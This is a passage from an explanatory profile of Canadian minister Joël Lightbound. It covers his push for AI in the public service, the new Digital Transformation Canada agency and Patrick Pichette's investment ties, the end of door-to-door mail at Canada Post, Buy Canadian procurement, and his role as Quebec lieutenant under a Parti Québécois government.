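The Prime Minister's Office listed Evan Solomon as Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in the same cabinet. Solomon, rather than Lightbound, is responsible for AI policy in the wider economy, including any successor to AIDA, which died with Bill C-27 in January 2025.

The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the public service, sets the rules for departments. Carney made Shafqat Ali its president in May 2025. Its secretariat runs the public service's AI strategy. The board's directive on automated decisions requires departments to assess a system's likely effects before they use it to make or support decisions about people.

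Lightbound's job is to buy technology and get it working across government. The three jobs overlap because the national AI strategy relies on federal purchases to help Canadian AI companies grow.

### What he has said about AI

As a minister, Lightbound has talked about AI mainly as a way to make government cheaper and better. Soon after his appointment, he told Pratka that his task was to find "another angle" on how to have "a more efficient state". He said new technology, including AI, would help, as would good practices from other countries. He wanted to slow the growth of government spending from an average of 9% a year to 2%, which was the Liberals' campaign target for day-to-day operating costs. He did not say how much of the slowdown he expected from AI.

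He was more definite by 10 February 2026, when he appeared before the House committee on government operations. In his opening statement, he referred twice to adopting AI "at scale", which he linked to replacing old computer systems and to "a leaner public service" (Public Services and Procurement Canada, *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates*, 2026). He said government had to become much more productive by "rightsizing", cutting red tape and waste, and adopting AI.

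"Rightsizing" meant cutting staff, and the November 2025 budget planned to shrink the public service to about 330,000 people, roughly 40,000 below its peak. A Treasury Board measure in the bill before the committee would let some employees aged 50 or over retire early without the usual pension penalty. Lightbound presented staff cuts and AI as parts of one plan, but he did not say that AI would replace the people who left or estimate how much work it could take over. Services will get slower if staff leave before the new systems work.

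In September 2026 he put more emphasis on Canadian companies. In a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office, he talked about "leveraging Canada's world-class AI ecosystem" to improve services, create opportunities for Canadian firms and strengthen digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and the systems that hold it. He also wanted to bring in Canada's best technologists to work with public servants.

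None of these statements deals with what could go wrong, such as an AI system wrongly refusing someone a benefit or exposing personal information. Lightbound could reasonably leave the general rules to the Treasury Board, but he is responsible for choosing and running tools that many departments will share, and a fault in one of them can affect many departments at once. His own department, PSPC, introduced a central pay system called Phoenix in 2016. It did not use AI, but it underpaid, overpaid or failed to pay tens of thousands of public servants.

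### Digital Transformation Canada

The Liberals proposed an office of digital transformation during the 2025 election campaign. That November's budget promised the office would remove obstacles to selling to the government and "hasten AI adoption", according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*. Carney launched the office on 3 September 2026 as Digital Transformation Canada, with Lightbound as the minister responsible.

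The new organisation takes over Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department. It also takes over the Canadian Digital Service, which helps departments build online services, and some functions of PSPC and the Treasury Board Secretariat.

A Conservative government tried a similar merger in 2011, when it created Shared Services Canada to combine departments' email, data centres and networks. In early 2016 the Auditor General reported limited progress. Digital Transformation Canada has a wider task because it will also work on public-facing services, but merging the teams will not by itself replace the old systems they maintain.

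The government gave the organisation three priorities:

- spread shared systems across departments, to reduce duplication and costs, use AI and other new technology better, and strengthen security and digital sovereignty
- give public servants modern, secure tools that cut paperwork
- use federal purchasing to help Canadian digital and AI companies test, expand and sell their products

The last of these carries out part of AI for All, the national AI strategy of June 2026. L'Écho de Laval's *La stratégie en IA d'Ottawa vise à augmenter l'adoption et donner confiance* (2026) describes the strategy's aims as wider adoption and public confidence. Under the strategy, the government promised to become an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, meaning a large, reliable early buyer whose contracts bring a young company steady revenue and make it easier to win other clients. Hemmadi reports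 that start-ups have long complained that federal procurement is too burdensome. Simpler contracts might therefore help them as much as a preference for Canadian suppliers.

These aims can conflict. A Canadian product may cost more or do less than an American one, and the government has not said which aim comes first then. Patrick Pichette, the organisation's chief executive, told a House committee in November 2026 that Canada is "very dependent on U.S. companies" and needs more control over its data and over who runs its infrastructure, according to Morrison. One reason for concern is that American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

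Digital Transformation Canada will also bring in private-sector specialists, including experts in advanced AI, for short assignments. They are meant to help public servants become better at judging, buying and using new technology. This could be a safeguard, because a department that cannot test a product has to rely on the seller's claims about it.

The 2026 budget set aside about $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, for IT projects to improve services and productivity. That is modest compared with the more than $2 billion a year that Shared Services Canada alone has been spending. The organisation also started work before Parliament had passed a law to establish it. The government included the legislation in its budget bill in late November 2026, and by the end of the month the bill had passed only first reading, a formality that comes before debate.

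Lightbound said on 30 November that federal websites have too many forms and passwords, and that the Auditor General had counted 90 different ways to sign in. He said that Canada was the only G7 country without a single entry point to its government portals. That comparison was too generous to the United States, whose tax agency has relied on a private sign-in company alongside the government's own service. But the Auditor General's count is reason enough to act.

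The same day, the Treasury Board Secretariat announced that intruders who appeared to be using AI-assisted tools had entered government networks in recent weeks. The foreign minister, Anita Anand, said the intrusion had temporarily shut down a portal for import and export permits. Noovo Info's *Le gouvernement fédéral ciblé par une cyberattaque menée avec l’aide de l’IA* (2026) reports that the secretariat did not say whether any data was compromised. The secretariat warned that AI can help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, leaving less time to respond.

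The attack supports Lightbound's case for replacing old, fragmented systems, which are hard to keep secure. It also makes the security of his planned single sign-in more important. One well-protected entry point is easier to defend than 90, but an attacker who got through it could reach far more.

### Patrick Pichette's business ties

Pichette was Google's chief financial officer from 2008 to 2015 and later chaired Twitter's board. When Carney appointed him, he was a partner at Inovia Capital, a Montreal investment firm, where he had led investments in the AI company Cohere and the financial company Wealthsimple. He had sat on Cohere's board since 2025.

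Toronto-based Cohere is one of Canada's best-known AI developers and an obvious candidate for the contracts that Digital Transformation Canada is supposed to direct to Canadian firms. In August 2025, Cohere signed an agreement with the federal government to look for uses of its technology in the public service.

Members of the government operations committee questioned Pichette about these ties on 19 November 2026. He said he had "cut all ties" with Cohere and resigned from Inovia, according to The Canadian Press' *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026). He called himself a "passive shareholder" and said he was working with the federal ethics commissioner and setting up a blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without consulting their owner. He had taken the job for $1 a year and planned to give a government stipend to charity.

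The concern is about his investments, so his low salary does not resolve it. A blind trust helps, but its owner knows which investments went into it and may still benefit if they do well. It would be more reassuring if he stayed out of any decision to buy from a company he had invested in.

On 3 December the government announced that Diederik van Liere, Wealthsimple's chief technology officer, would take a similar role at Digital Transformation Canada. Van Liere had managed more than 600 people at Wealthsimple and was earlier director of data science at Shopify, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa taps Wealthsimple's chief tech officer to streamline government services* (2026). This is strong experience that few Canadian technology companies could offer, but the hire means that two of the organisation's senior figures have links to companies in Inovia's portfolio.

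### The end of door-to-door mail

Lightbound's most disruptive decision as minister concerned Canada Post, a Crown corporation he is responsible for. The government owns it but does not run it day to day. On 25 September 2025 he announced that Canada Post would be allowed to end door-to-door delivery at about 4 million addresses and move them to community mailboxes, banks of locked boxes that serve a street or neighbourhood. It could also close some rural post offices and send more letters by land instead of air.

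Lightbound justified the changes by citing Canada Post's losses, which he put at about $10 million a day. The government's own forecast for 2025 was a loss of close to $1.5 billion, or about $4 million a day, so his figure cannot be the average for the whole year. Even the smaller loss was serious for a company that had lost money every year since 2018. Canadians were sending far fewer letters than they had 20 years earlier, and private couriers had taken much of the parcel business.

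The government expected the new mailboxes to save close to $400 million a year, roughly a quarter of the forecast loss and not enough to return Canada Post to profit. About three-quarters of addresses already had no delivery to the door, which made it harder to argue that the rest needed it. But walking to a mailbox in winter is difficult for many older and disabled people, and fewer delivery routes mean fewer jobs for letter carriers.

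The decision also reversed Liberal policy. In 2015, when Lightbound first ran for Parliament, his party promised to save home mail delivery, which the Conservatives planned to end, and the Trudeau government later stopped the conversions. But by 2025 the losses had grown, and an inquiry led by the mediator William Kaplan had recommended lifting the restrictions.

The Canadian Union of Postal Workers called a national strike within hours of the announcement. The union represents about 55,000 employees and had been negotiating with Canada Post since late 2023. Lightbound met its leaders in early October, and on 11 October the union switched to rotating strikes, which let mail move again. The union and Canada Post reached an agreement in principle on 21 November. Lévesque described the reaction to Lightbound's announcement as fairly minimal, which may be true of the wider public but not of the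 postal workers.

In his February 2026 committee appearance, Lightbound defended a proposal to let Canada Post set its own stamp prices instead of needing cabinet's approval to raise them. The bill would require Canada Post to consider whether its prices were fair and reasonable and, as far as possible, enough to cover its costs. Prices for bulk mailers with special agreements and for experimental services would be exempt from this requirement.

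Some people feared that this would end free postage for blind people and cheap postage for library books. Lightbound told the committee that there was "no change in policy direction" and that both would continue. But the bill's new section on postage guaranteed neither service, and another clause deleted the definition of "library material" from the act. Lightbound cited an international postal convention that still gave free mail for blind people some protection. He mentioned no similar obligation for library books, so libraries had to rely mainly on his assurance.

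The government expected most of the move to community mailboxes to take three or four years, and the whole move to take up to nine. On that schedule, most affected addresses would still have had delivery to the door in late 2026.

### Buying Canadian and buying for defence

Lightbound's department also carries out the Buy Canadian policy, which took effect in December 2025 and gives priority to Canadian suppliers and materials, at first in federal contracts of $25 million or more. In his February 2026 statement, he described it as a way to protect Canadian workers and industries. The policy may also raise prices by limiting competition, which would work against his aim of slowing spending growth. Military buying has its own organisation, the Defence Investment Agency, which Carney launched in October 2025 to speed up major purchases. Stephen Fuhr, the secretary of state for defence procurement,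 has had more direct responsibility for that work, although PSPC supports the agency.

### Quebec lieutenant under a Parti Québécois government

On 1 December 2025, Carney also made Lightbound his Quebec lieutenant. Lightbound said the most important part of the job was making sure Ottawa heard Quebec's interests. He told Lévesque he wanted to develop jobs in defence and critical minerals, deal with the cost of living, and make the Liberals more visible outside Quebec's cities. His two jobs reinforce each other here, because his department handles much of the government's buying. Other provinces may reasonably watch how he balances them.

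Lightbound had already criticised the Quebec government's changing plans for a "third link" across the river from Quebec City, in his own region, to Lévis. In May 2025 he promised part of a $3 billion national transit fund to Quebec City's planned tramway, and said the province needed to make the project a priority too.

The lieutenancy became more important on 5 October 2026, when the pro-independence Parti Québécois (PQ) won the provincial election. It took 59 seats, short of the 64 needed for a majority, according to Global News' *Quebec premier-designate Paul St-Pierre Plamondon to be sworn in* (2026). Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, the party's leader, had promised a referendum on independence during a first term. The independence side lost the previous two, in 1980 and 1995.

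After the vote, Plamondon said that a referendum was not an immediate priority and that he would concentrate on homelessness and the cost of living, according to Global News' *PQ leader says referendum not immediate priority as he prepares to lead* (2026). But Morin (2026), in *Catherine Gentilcore*, reports that he assigned his deputy premier to prepare for one. Quebec's legislature has to approve the question, so the PQ would need votes from at least one other party to hold a referendum.

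For now, Lightbound mostly has to handle ordinary business with a government that wants to leave Canada. He and Plamondon both consider the cost of living a priority, so they can work together on it. They also have a reason to compete, because a federal program that visibly helps Quebecers weakens the case for independence, while a failed one strengthens it. Duclos expects that if there is a referendum, Lightbound will have to explain to Quebecers what they gain from Canada and to other Canadians what Quebec contributes.
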